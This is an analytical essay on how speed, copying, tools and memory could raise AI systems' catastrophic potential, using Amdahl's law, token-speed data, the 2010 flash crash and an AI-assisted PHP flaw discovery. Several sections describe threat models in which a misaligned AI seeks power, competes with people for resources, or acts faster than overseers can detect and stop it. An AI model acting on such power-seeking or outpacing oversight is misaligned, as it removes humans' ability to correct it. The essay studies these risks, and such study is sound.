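# Speed, Copying, Tools and Memory: Which AI Capability Amplifiers Matter for Catastrophic Risk

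## What capability amplifiers are and how they could bear on catastrophe

A capability amplifier is a feature that raises what an AI system can achieve without improving its cognitive skill, meaning how well it reasons, plans and learns. For example, the operators of a system that does office work about as well as a competent person could run it faster, run many copies in parallel, give it tools and access to other systems, or let it hold more material in memory at once. Amplifiers matter to the study of catastrophic risk because one well-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts from a machine far more intelligent than any human. If speed, copying, tools or memory can partly substitute for that intelligence, systems might pose the same danger without superhuman cognitive skill.

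Suppose the worker audits company accounts, and an audit takes it a week. Each amplifier can help with this work without teaching the worker any more accounting. At ten times the speed, it finishes an audit in half a working day. Ten copies finish ten audits in a week, but each audit still takes a week. With a login to the company's bank, the worker can check payments against the bank's own records instead of trusting the paperwork. With a larger memory, it can compare an invoice from January with one from November without rereading everything in between.

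### What the worker consists of

Today the worker would be a language model. Developers train this kind of program through a process that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word or part of a word. Running a model after training is called inference, and the computing power used is called inference compute. Each running instance of the model is a copy. The weights are a file, so an operator with enough chips can start many copies from the same weights, each beginning with everything the model learned in training. The copies diverge once they read different text.

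A copy can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit is its context window, the nearest thing it has to working memory. Material outside the window has no effect on the copy unless something puts it back. This is usually done by the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, keeps notes, and feeds the result of each action back in before the next. A copy that pursues a task over many steps in such a loop is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Tools and much of memory belong to the system, so a company can change them without training a model.

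Inference compute is harder to classify, because the same chips can run one copy faster, run more copies, or let one copy write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to further training after the initial stage and to extra computation at the time of use. If the weights are unchanged, longer reasoning belongs with speed, because a faster model can do more reasoning by the same deadline. Training a model to use long reasoning well is different, because it changes the weights and probably the model's skill.

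### Bostrom's three forms

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways for an intellect to exceed the human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes all three. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people carry out tasks that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes. Speed and collective size are amplifiers, while quality is cognitive skill.

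How much speed helps compared with numbers depends on the task. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit faster than one. A collective has to divide the job and spend effort on communication between the parts. *Superintelligence 5* infers that a comparable fast mind can do anything a collective can do at least as well. The one exception it considers is a group whose members bring different knowledge and approaches. That exception looks even weaker for copies of a single model, since they all start with the same knowledge.

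Bostrom also distinguished direct reach, the tasks a system is good at now, from indirect reach, which includes whatever it could achieve by first building something else. He argued that the three forms differ in direct reach but share the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. If that is right, an amplifier can be a way of acquiring skill, and a comparison that holds skill fixed describes only one point in time. Much depends on how long this process takes. People may have years to respond before fast or numerous systems produce a cleverer one, or very little time.

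Definitions of superintelligence have not always included collectives. Bostrom's 1998 article *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This reasoning is still relevant, because a very large group that excels at work that divides well can still be hopeless when a task needs one quick answer.

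### Sotala's catalogue

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives a longer list, in four groups, of advantages that a mind running on a computer might have over a biological one. The right-hand column below adds a division into skill and amplifiers that is not in the paper.

| Group | Advantages | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Faster step-by-step processing; more parallel processing and memory | Speed and memory |
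| Self-improvement | Better algorithms; new specialized mental modules; editable motivation | Cognitive skill |
| Co-operation | Copying; shared goals; clearer communication; transfer of skills | The number of copies and what they can do together |
| Human handicaps | Freedom from biases and limits that hamper people | Cognitive skill |

Sotala points out that a mind 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month every year. Adding hardware can speed up the parallel parts of a task, which can proceed at the same time, but not the serial parts, where each step must wait for the one before. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job can be divided among n processors, the job runs 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast. If nine tenths of the job can be divided, a thousand processors make it just under ten times as fast. When a task limits the speedup in this way, Sotala suggests that the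 surplus hardware might instead act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations in one decision.

The catalogue has no separate heading for tools and access. They fit under what Sotala calls optimization power, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. Unlike intelligence, which rests on mental faculties, optimization power also depends on the agent's allies and resources. Sotala sees the central danger as digital minds that collectively have more optimization power than humanity and very different goals.

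Fourteen years later, the list looks much less speculative. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, gives a similar one: input and output speed, processing speed, working memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and the sharing of experience between instances. An operator can copy a system's accumulated memory as well as its code, and current models can take in several books in seconds. More computing power increases every item on the list, so the gap between people and machines would widen in these respects even if the machines became no more skilled.

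### Supercapability and supernumerosity

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe how AI systems that sought power might get it. One way is supercapability, which means being far better than people at tasks useful for gaining power, such as running misinformation campaigns, developing weapons or making money on the stock market. Another is supernumerosity. Software is easy to copy, so capable AIs could become very numerous, and if they co-operated, their numbers alone might win them substantial power. Bales and colleagues credit this argument to the writer Holden Karnofsky. They add that people might give power away because the systems are useful, as when a military hands control of its drones to AI.

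These terms do not exactly match the distinction between skill and amplifiers. Supercapability concerns how well a system performs tasks, regardless of what produces that performance, so a system with ordinary skill and extraordinary speed could qualify wherever the fastest actor wins. Supernumerosity is a clearer example of an amplifier, but it also requires the systems to co-operate, which having many of them does not ensure.

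### Where the line blurs

A client who receives a sound legal brief an hour after asking for it cannot tell whether a brilliant lawyer wrote it or an ordinary one who somehow had three months. The difference appears only on problems that the ordinary lawyer would not solve in any amount of time.

Some definitions of superintelligence contain this ambiguity. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. They use "superintelligence" for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-co-ordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They also say that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. Running more instances at higher speed could therefore take a system some of the way from AGI to superintelligence,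 and one could not tell from the label "superintelligent" how much of the difference was due to skill.

Memory blurs the line in a different way, because it can make a new task possible. If a contract contradicts itself on pages 3 and 900, a copy that can never have both pages in view may miss the contradiction however well it reads. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves a mathematical version of this for transformers, the network design behind most language models. Given an input of length n and a context window of length s(n), with s(n) at least n, transformers whose own size stays fixed can solve exactly those yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to s(n).

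The proof shows that a computer can imitate the transformer by storing the latest s(n) tokens and using a similar amount of scratch space. It also shows that for any program that uses s(n) memory and takes t(n) steps, there is a fixed-size transformer that reaches the same result in roughly t(n) × s(n) steps of written reasoning. The result holds however long the transformer runs, so extra speed cannot make up for a window that is too short.

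The theorem does not apply directly to products, because it shows that suitable weights exist but does not guarantee that training finds them. *Position* (2026), a paper on context management, adds that real language models have a fixed, finite window and handle longer inputs by managing what goes into it. An agent's usable memory therefore depends on its scaffold's notes and files as well as on the window.

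Psychologists' tests count speed and memory as parts of intelligence, which blurs the line between intelligence and its amplifiers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts such tests to AI and scores ten abilities, including working memory and speed, at up to 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57. Working memory accounts for 2 of the 30 points gained and speed for none, so nearly all the measured improvement came from other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that very long context windows can hide a model's inability to store new long-term memories, and that search tools can hide unreliable recall. An amplifier may therefore make up for a missing skill on a short job but fail on one that requires weeks of accumulated experience.

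### Catastrophe and the routes to it

Bales and colleagues use "catastrophic" for globally devastating harm and for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. "Existential catastrophe" is a narrower term for human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Permanent harm is harder to cause, so a burst of speed or copying might be enough to do enormous harm but far from enough to make it irreversible.

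One route to catastrophe is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes a version of this argument in which copies matter a great deal. Large projects have always needed many workers, which has held back projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. In this argument, AI labor removes that obstacle for a plotter who lacks willing workers rather than intelligence. AI Impacts concedes that the argument doesn't establish how large this effect is.

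Another route to catastrophe is losing control of a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might seek power because resources and continued operation help with a wide variety of goals, and Bales and colleagues describe how this could lead it to compete with people for resources and influence. Developers might deploy it anyway because rivals put them under pressure or because it appeared safe in testing. Amplifiers mostly affect whether the system could succeed and do not create its unintended aims, but they can make a rare fault matter. A failure that occurs once in ten thousand tasks would seldom be seen in a single worker, but it would happen about once a day in a fleet that completes ten thousand tasks a day.

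The remaining route is gradual handover, in which people pass decisions to AI because it decides better, faster or more cheaply, until they can no longer take those decisions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this erosion of human control through over-reliance "passive loss of control". The underlying argument is that people lose control because they are inferior decision-makers. AI Impacts notes that this argument may also work if AI's advantage is speed, number or co-ordination rather than better thinking. It also gives a counter-argument, that owning software far superior to themselves has not generally disempowered people. That seems persuasive for spreadsheets, which run only when instructed, but less so for agents that choose their own next step.

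### The fixed-skill test

We can find out what an amplifier contributes by holding skill fixed, changing only that amplifier, and seeing how each route to catastrophe is affected. The amplifier opens a route if it makes an impossible step possible, and widens a route if it makes an already possible step cheaper, quicker or more likely to succeed. The route stays shut if the obstacle was something else. In experiments, the closest we can get to holding skill fixed is to keep the model's weights unchanged.

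*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilization might fail, makes a related distinction, separating cognitive capability from autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority and co-ordination. It considers all of these in relation to the surrounding institutions and controls. It offers no formula for combining them and does not assume that more of any one means more risk. On this analysis, superhuman cognitive performance does not by itself establish existential danger, and a system can become highly consequential without being superior in every respect.

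An attack on a computer network might require ten competent people working at their keyboards during the same two hours. One copy of a human-level AI worker could not carry it out. Ten copies could, and so could one copy running at ten times the speed, provided it never had to wait for anything outside the machine. A larger memory would not help. If the worker had no connection to the target, neither ten copies nor a connection would be enough alone, but the two together would be. Amplifiers tested one at a time can therefore each look harmless, so a test result means little unless the testers state what the system already had. The risk also depends on who has the amplifier, since the network's owner can use ten copies to guard it.

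## How faster thinking changes what an AI can finish

One copy of an AI running at ten times the speed could replace ten network attackers only if it never had to wait for anything outside the machine. Most work involves some waiting, so what a faster system can finish depends on how much faster it thinks and how much of the job is thinking. Companies publish many figures relevant to thinking speed but very few on the share of a job that is thinking, although that share often decides the outcome.

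### What sets a model's speed

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model cannot start one until it has finished the previous one. For every token, the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory. The chipmaker Cerebras (2026) explains that ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) have their memory and the cores that do the arithmetic on separate chips, and that for a large model, moving data between them limits the speed. If each token requires 100 gigabytes of weights and the memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second, the model can add at most 80 tokens a second to an answer, however fast the arithmetic is.

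Smaller models are faster because they have fewer weights to fetch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a smaller coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second. But a smaller model is usually also less skilled, so this is not purely amplification.

Adding GPUs lets an operator serve more people, but speeding up a single answer is harder. The operator has to split the model across the GPUs, which must then synchronize after every layer. According to Cerebras, adding more chips eventually makes the answer slower. The company instead makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the cores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras spreads its layers over several.

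The operator also decides how many users share the hardware. Once a chip has fetched some weights, it can use them to compute the next token for many users at once, instead of fetching them again for each user. But each step takes longer as the group grows, so everyone's answer arrives more slowly. Premium fast modes share the hardware among fewer users. Vercel, which resells access to models, describes Anthropic's fast mode as giving more computing power to each request.

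### Current speeds

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens a second (*GPT-6 Astra*) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 62 (*Claude Fable 5.1*). Both models came out in September 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced its model with GPT-6.2 Astra. Fast modes generate tokens much more quickly. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, up to 14 times the standard speed. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports a speedup of up to 8 times for GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's GPUs.

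Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. A 2018 study by Vivek Dhakal and colleagues of 136 million keystrokes found an average typing speed of 52 words a minute. The table converts between words and tokens by counting a token as three quarters of a word.

| Reader or writer | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
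|---|---|---|
| Person typing | about 1 | 52 |
| Person reading | about 5 | 238 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 45–49 | 2,000–2,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, standard | 62 | 2,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast (8 times the standard figure) | up to 360–390 | up to 16,000–18,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 34,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | over 45,000 |

At standard speed, a leading model writes about 40 times as fast as a person types, and GPT-5.6 Sol in its fast mode writes about 650 times as fast. Models read text much faster than they write it, because the whole input is there from the start and the hardware can process its tokens in parallel.

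Buyers pay more for speed, but the premium has been falling. In February 2026, Anthropic's new fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers up to 2.5 times the speed on a newer model for twice the normal price, $80 per million output tokens instead of $40.

These products come close to a real test of faster thinking with skill held fixed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* states that the same model runs faster, with no change in its capabilities. Cerebras likewise lists GPT-5.6 Sol's weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as unchanged.

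### Why tokens per second is a poor measure of thinking speed

GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, which control how much reasoning it writes before it answers. Its token speed is almost the same at all five. On Artificial Analysis' set of tests, it takes 3.1 minutes per task and scores 43 at the lowest setting, while at the highest it takes 19.2 minutes and scores 57. Token speed alone therefore doesn't show the roughly sixfold difference in how long the work takes.

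A model that produces tokens faster than another can still take longer to finish, because it may write more of them. Claude Fable 5.1 produces tokens over a third faster than GPT-6 Astra does at its highest setting, but it wrote 110 million tokens to complete the tests, while Astra wrote 54 million. At those rates, Fable 5.1 would take nearly 50% longer. Time per task among current models ranges from 0.6 minutes for GPT-6 Luna at low effort (Artificial Analysis, *Comparison of Models*) to 63.5 minutes for Solar Pro 4, a much weaker model from Upstage (Artificial Analysis, *LLM Leaderboard*). Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest score on the list but is one of the slower models, at 41.5 minutes per task.

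Comparing a model with a person by words per minute is even worse, because someone who types 52 words a minute doesn't think at that rate. A lawyer may spend an afternoon on one clause, or see immediately what is wrong with it without putting the reason into words. It would be fairer to time the model and the person on the same job, done to the same standard.

Artificial Analysis calculates minutes per task by dividing the tokens written by the output speed, so the figure leaves out time that an agent spends waiting for a program to run or a web page to load. OpenAI reports a broader measure, which includes simulated delays, for OSWorld 2.0, a test in which models operate a computer. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75. GPT-6 Astra also scored higher, so some of the time saved probably reflects greater skill.

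The effort settings show how speed can improve results even when the model's skill stays the same. If Ultrafast ran eight times as fast throughout, GPT-6 Astra's highest setting would take 2.4 minutes per task, which is less than its lowest setting takes at standard speed. With a limit of three minutes per task, the same weights would score 57 instead of 43. The returns diminish quickly, though. Going from the third setting to the highest more than doubles the number of tokens but raises the score only from 55 to 57.

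### From ten times human speed to a million

Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence in the book *Superintelligence* is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer copy of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. This avoids the problem of measurement because the mind is the same, so its speed is simply how many times faster it runs than the original brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

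A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would do four years of thinking in about three and a half hours, and one running at a million times human speed would do a thousand years of thinking in a little under nine. But the outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, which would feel like more than an hour at 10,000 times human speed. *Superintelligence 5* mentions Bostrom's suggestion that the mind might partly cope by being very small or living in a virtual world.

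According to the same chapter, electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. But a large model needs an enormous number of component operations to produce one token, so thought on a computer would not necessarily be ten million times faster.

Forecasts about actual AI systems are much lower. In the 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world or other software may slow it down. He later writes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than people, yet gives an imagined country of AIs only ten cognitive actions for each human one. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Measured by typing speed, current products already reach or exceed the range of 10 to 100, but the previous comparisons showed that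 typing speed is a poor measure.

### Amdahl's law for a whole project

Amdahl's law, which Sotala's paper applies to processors, works for any job in which only one part gets faster. Let the whole job take one unit of time. Call the share that gets faster p, and the factor by which it gets faster s. The unaffected share, 1 − p, takes as long as it did before. The other part now takes p/s. The job's new length is (1 − p) + p/s, and so:

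overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An AI that is as skilled as a person but thinks 50 times as fast shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If a project would take the person 100 days and 60 of those are thinking, the 60 days shrink to 1.2 and the other 40 remain, so the AI finishes in 41.2 days, 2.4 times as fast. If 95 of the days are thinking, they shrink to 1.9 and the other 5 remain, so the AI finishes in 6.9 days, 14.5 times as fast.

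| Thinking speed | 60 of 100 days are thinking | 95 of 100 days are thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 46.0 days | 14.5 days |
| 50 times | 41.2 days | 6.9 days |
| 100 times | 40.6 days | 6.0 days |
| 10,000 times | 40.0 days | 5.0 days |

Thinking ten times faster gives the first project nearly all the benefit it can get from speed. Going from 50 times faster to a million times faster would save only about one more day, while halving the waiting time would save 20 days. Bostrom's larger speedups matter only for work that involves almost no waiting. If waiting makes up even a twentieth of a job, faster thinking can't make the whole job more than 20 times faster.

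Measurements show the same gap between token speed and finished work. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) compares the fast and standard versions of the model on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. The fast version completed the tasks 5.6 times as fast with no loss of quality, although OpenAI advertises tokens at up to 14 times the standard speed. Putting s = 14 into the formula gives p ≈ 0.88, so about 88% of the original time went on producing tokens. At that share, even infinitely fast output would have made the tasks less than nine times as fast. The estimate is rough, and the measurement comes from a company that sells the hardware. If the average gain in token speed was below 14, the share was higher. The tasks were also done entirely on a computer, where the share is probably high.

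The law assumes that the job stays the same size. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that people given more processors often take on a larger problem instead of solving the old one sooner. An AI could use faster thinking in a similar way. During the 40 days of waiting in the first project, an AI thinking 50 times as fast as a person could do as much further thinking as a person would in 2,000 days. The project would still take about six weeks, but its plans could be much better.

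### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known case against expecting too much from fast or powerful thought. Kelly's 2008 essay *Thinkism* is named for the belief that enough intelligence could solve problems such as ageing by thought alone. The essay argues that discovery also requires observation. Cells age at their own pace, trials on patients run in calendar time, and even vastly cleverer physicists would learn little new about subatomic particles without a collider. In terms of Amdahl's law, the objection is that p, the share of the work that speeds up, is too small in much of science for s, the speedup, to matter greatly. Kelly was arguing against hopes for greater intelligence of any kind, but the objection applies more strongly to speed, since a more skilled mind might at least find a shortcut that others had missed.

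One reply is that simulation can replace experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of many proteins in minutes, where laboratory work could take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that people had already determined by experiment. Kelly anticipated this reply, arguing that people still have to check a simulation against the thing it simulates, at the speed of the real thing. So simulation helps least with new problems, where people haven't already done the slow experimental work.

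The reply that extra thinking can improve the choice of experiments seems stronger. Suppose a fault has 1,000 possible causes and each test takes a week. Testing the causes one at a time would take almost ten years on average. If a researcher can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes, ten weeks are enough. Designing such tests may take a lot of thought, which a fast system can do while the previous test is running. It also has time to search old papers for results that make some tests unnecessary. How much this helps depends on skill, because a mediocre experimenter may never think of a test that rules out half the causes, even with unlimited time.

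Finally, some fields involve very little waiting. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and an experiment in software usually means running the program, which may take seconds. Harris describes coding agents that repeatedly edit, test and debug. Faster output shortens every step except the test itself. Apparent waiting time can also include the model's own working time. OpenAI's researchers commonly started a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. The company now sees its fast mode allowing several rounds in a working day, which would be impossible if the experiments themselves took all night.

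Kelly's objection is therefore a good argument against predictions that a fast AI would cure ageing in a week, but it is less reassuring about harmful projects. A 2.4-fold gain, the result for the project with 40 days of waiting, would still shorten a ten-year weapons programme to about four years. The objection is also about discovering new things, and many harmful projects use known methods.

### Which dangerous work is mostly thinking

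Finding flaws in software is close to the case in which 95 of 100 days are spent thinking. An attacker who has a copy of a program can read its code, try an attack and see the result on their own computer, without waiting for anyone. Writing the attack code, composing fraudulent messages and sorting through stolen documents also require little waiting. Breaking into a particular organization involves more waiting, for example for an employee to open an email or an administrator to log in, and faster thinking shortens the preparation but not these delays.

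Much of the time needed to make a biological weapon is spent waiting. A fast AI could shorten the reading, the design work and the diagnosis of failures, but cultures grow at their own rate, materials take days to arrive and a spoiled batch means starting again. Building missiles, drones or factories is slower still. In AI research, writing code for an experiment is quick, but training a large model may take weeks.

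Faster thinking does little to speed up political persuasion, which is mostly waiting for people to respond. A model with enough hardware can draft a million personal messages in a morning, but people take days to answer, trust in a new source may take months to build, and elections happen on fixed dates. Gradual handover has a similar limit, because institutions change their procedures slowly even when the systems they are tempted to adopt are very fast.

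Speed alone would help an AI cause a catastrophe through software far more than through laboratories, factories or public opinion. But an AI that gained control of an existing stock of weapons or an automated factory would not have to spend years building one, and most of the remaining work might be done on a computer, where speed would help.

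## How machine speed affects human control

A system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person may finish a whole project only 2.4 times as fast, but that can still be too fast for the people supervising it. For control, the system's speed matters only relative to how quickly they can notice what it is doing, understand it, decide whether to object and then act.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares controlling fast AI to stopping a car. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes one second to react travels 30 metres before touching the brake, and better brakes can't shorten that distance.

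### The argument and its weak points

The argument starts from the claim that AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. AI Impacts concedes that AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have. *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply by an AI researcher, objects that "very rapid" is vague and points to the many obstacles to adopting even existing AI. Amdahl's law partly supports this objection, since work that involves a lot of waiting speeds up very little. The claim is much more likely to hold for events that happen entirely in software.

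AI Impacts then argues that faster change reduces people's control, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Control here includes foreseeing problems and adjusting course as well as handling emergencies. Even the researcher accepts this step in the argument. But people can also speed up, as AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes in a counterargument. A regulator with an AI assistant could get through 10,000 public comments in a day instead of months. Regulation has other slow parts, though, and the assistant does less to help legislators agree.

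A much stronger claim is that events could become so fast that human involvement is negligible. The researcher replies that people will always be involved, if only as the AI's designers, and that only the extreme end of the spectrum threatens human existence. The second point seems right, but the first is less comforting because designers make their choices before they know what will go wrong, and they won't necessarily be there to intervene when it does.

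Finally, AI Impacts claims that a future without continuing human involvement would probably be bad by human standards. The main objection is that societies may survive mostly because millions of people adapt separately to whatever happens, rather than because anyone steers deliberately. But steering has sometimes worked. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to limit them. The damage grew slowly enough to allow those 13 years. Separate adaptation also takes time, so a fast enough change would weaken both protections.

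The argument also depends on something going wrong, because a lack of human involvement might do little harm if fast systems reliably did what people wanted. Speed makes misalignment, misuse and ordinary mistakes more dangerous because it leaves less time to correct them. AI Impacts adds that the same reasoning would justify worry about many other technologies, and that a prediction of human extinction needs unusually strong evidence. These are good reasons not to think speed alone would cause extinction, but a fast failure would still be hard to stop.

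### Four versions of the argument

AI Impacts distinguishes four things that might speed up. The table adds rough estimates of how long people usually need to respond to each.

| What gets faster | What people have to do in time | Time they usually need |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' actions | Stop an attack, a trade or a strike | Minutes to days |
| AI progress | Test new systems and write rules for them | Months to years |
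| Development of new weapons | Build defences and negotiate limits | Years |
| Social change | Retrain workers, pass laws and reform institutions | Years to decades |

Running an unchanged model faster directly speeds up only its actions, because laboratories, factories and people still limit how quickly new weapons can be developed and society can change.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, argued in 2021 that if highly capable AI arrives soon after the first serious warning signs, researchers and governments will have little time to act on the evidence. Faster AI progress can also make faster actions harder to supervise. A team that has spent six months learning how one model fails may find that its company has already replaced it.

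### A model of response time

Suppose a malicious program is spreading through a company's computers and the number infected doubles every hour. Call the doubling time d and the time until the response takes effect T. The infection ends up 2^(T/d) times its original size, where:

T = time to detect + time to decide + time to act

If the staff take four hours to notice the infection, three to agree to shut down the network and two to do it, T is nine hours and the infection grows 512-fold. Saving an hour at any stage halves the final size. Better monitoring might save three hours, and so might letting the night engineer shut down the network without waking a director.

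| Response time | Growth if the infection doubles every hour | Growth if it doubles every half hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 512 times | 262,144 times |
| 6 hours | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 hours | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 hour | 2 times | 4 times |

AI may also speed up defence, but this would offset faster attacks only if it sped up every stage of the response. In the model, damage depends only on the ratio of T to d, so it would stay the same if AI made both the attack and the response ten times as fast. But suppose the infection doubles every six minutes, and AI cuts detection to 24 minutes and action to 12, while the directors still take three hours to decide. The response then takes 3 hours and 36 minutes, which is long enough for 36 doublings instead of nine. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the human decision doesn't speed up.

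Real incidents eventually stop doubling. If the company has 5,000 computers, a single infection that doubles every six minutes reaches all of them in about an hour and a quarter. After that, there are no uninfected computers left to protect, so only safeguards already in place would have helped. Some harm doesn't grow but happens all at once. In a mistaken missile strike, for example, people have to catch the mistake before the missile lands.

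### The flash crash of 2010

This problem arose in the US stock market long before language models. May 6, 2010 was already a nervous day because of bad economic news from Europe, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures trading. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were together worth over $4 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

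Trading volume was a poor guide to the number of buyers, because other firms' fast trading programs were buying contracts and reselling them almost immediately, often to each other. As volume rose, the rule made the selling program sell faster, even though there were few real buyers. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, mostly within minutes.

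At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, then began to recover, although the original program kept selling until 2:51. Five seconds is barely enough time for a person to read a screen, but the pause interrupted the programs' reactions to one another and gave buyers a chance to return. The exchange had set the rule in advance, so nobody had to decide during the crash. Understanding the event took far longer, with regulators releasing preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings after 147, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

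Regulators extended the idea to individual shares before they had the full findings. In May 2010 the chair of the SEC, which regulates the stock market, said it was working with the exchanges to limit how far a share's price could move before trading paused. A rule adopted that June stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A system introduced in 2013 blocks trades outside a moving band of prices and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

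Stock markets are unusually easy to pause. Orders go through exchanges that can refuse them, and a halt applies to every trader, so nobody loses out to a rival by waiting. Exchanges can also cancel some trades afterwards, as they did with the most extreme ones that day.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Nobody can halt attacks on websites in the same way. The programming language PHP runs roughly 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The dates below come mainly from Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and the release time comes from EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

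| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 30 | Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif begins an AI-assisted audit of PHP |
| August 11 | Calif reports a working attack to PHP's developers |
| October 17 | Decoy servers run by Amazon record an apparent attempt to use the flaws |
| October 20 | The flaws' identification numbers leak on an internet forum |
| October 21, 07:41 UTC | A software supplier, Chainguard, releases fixed files too early |
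| October 21, 13:40 UTC | PHP releases the patches |

AI made discovery much faster. A PHP developer had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, but the team couldn't show that anyone could exploit it. Austin, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported an attack 12 days after starting work. Skill was still essential. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports Calif's view that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. But the firm used only generally available models, so an attacker with similar expertise could have done the same.

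The fix took 71 days from Calif's report, even though researchers also used AI to test the patches. Work on the flaw found in 2024 had already stalled for months, which the PHP Foundation blamed on decision-making by consensus and a shortage of specialists, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Faster analysis does little to speed up decisions made by consensus.

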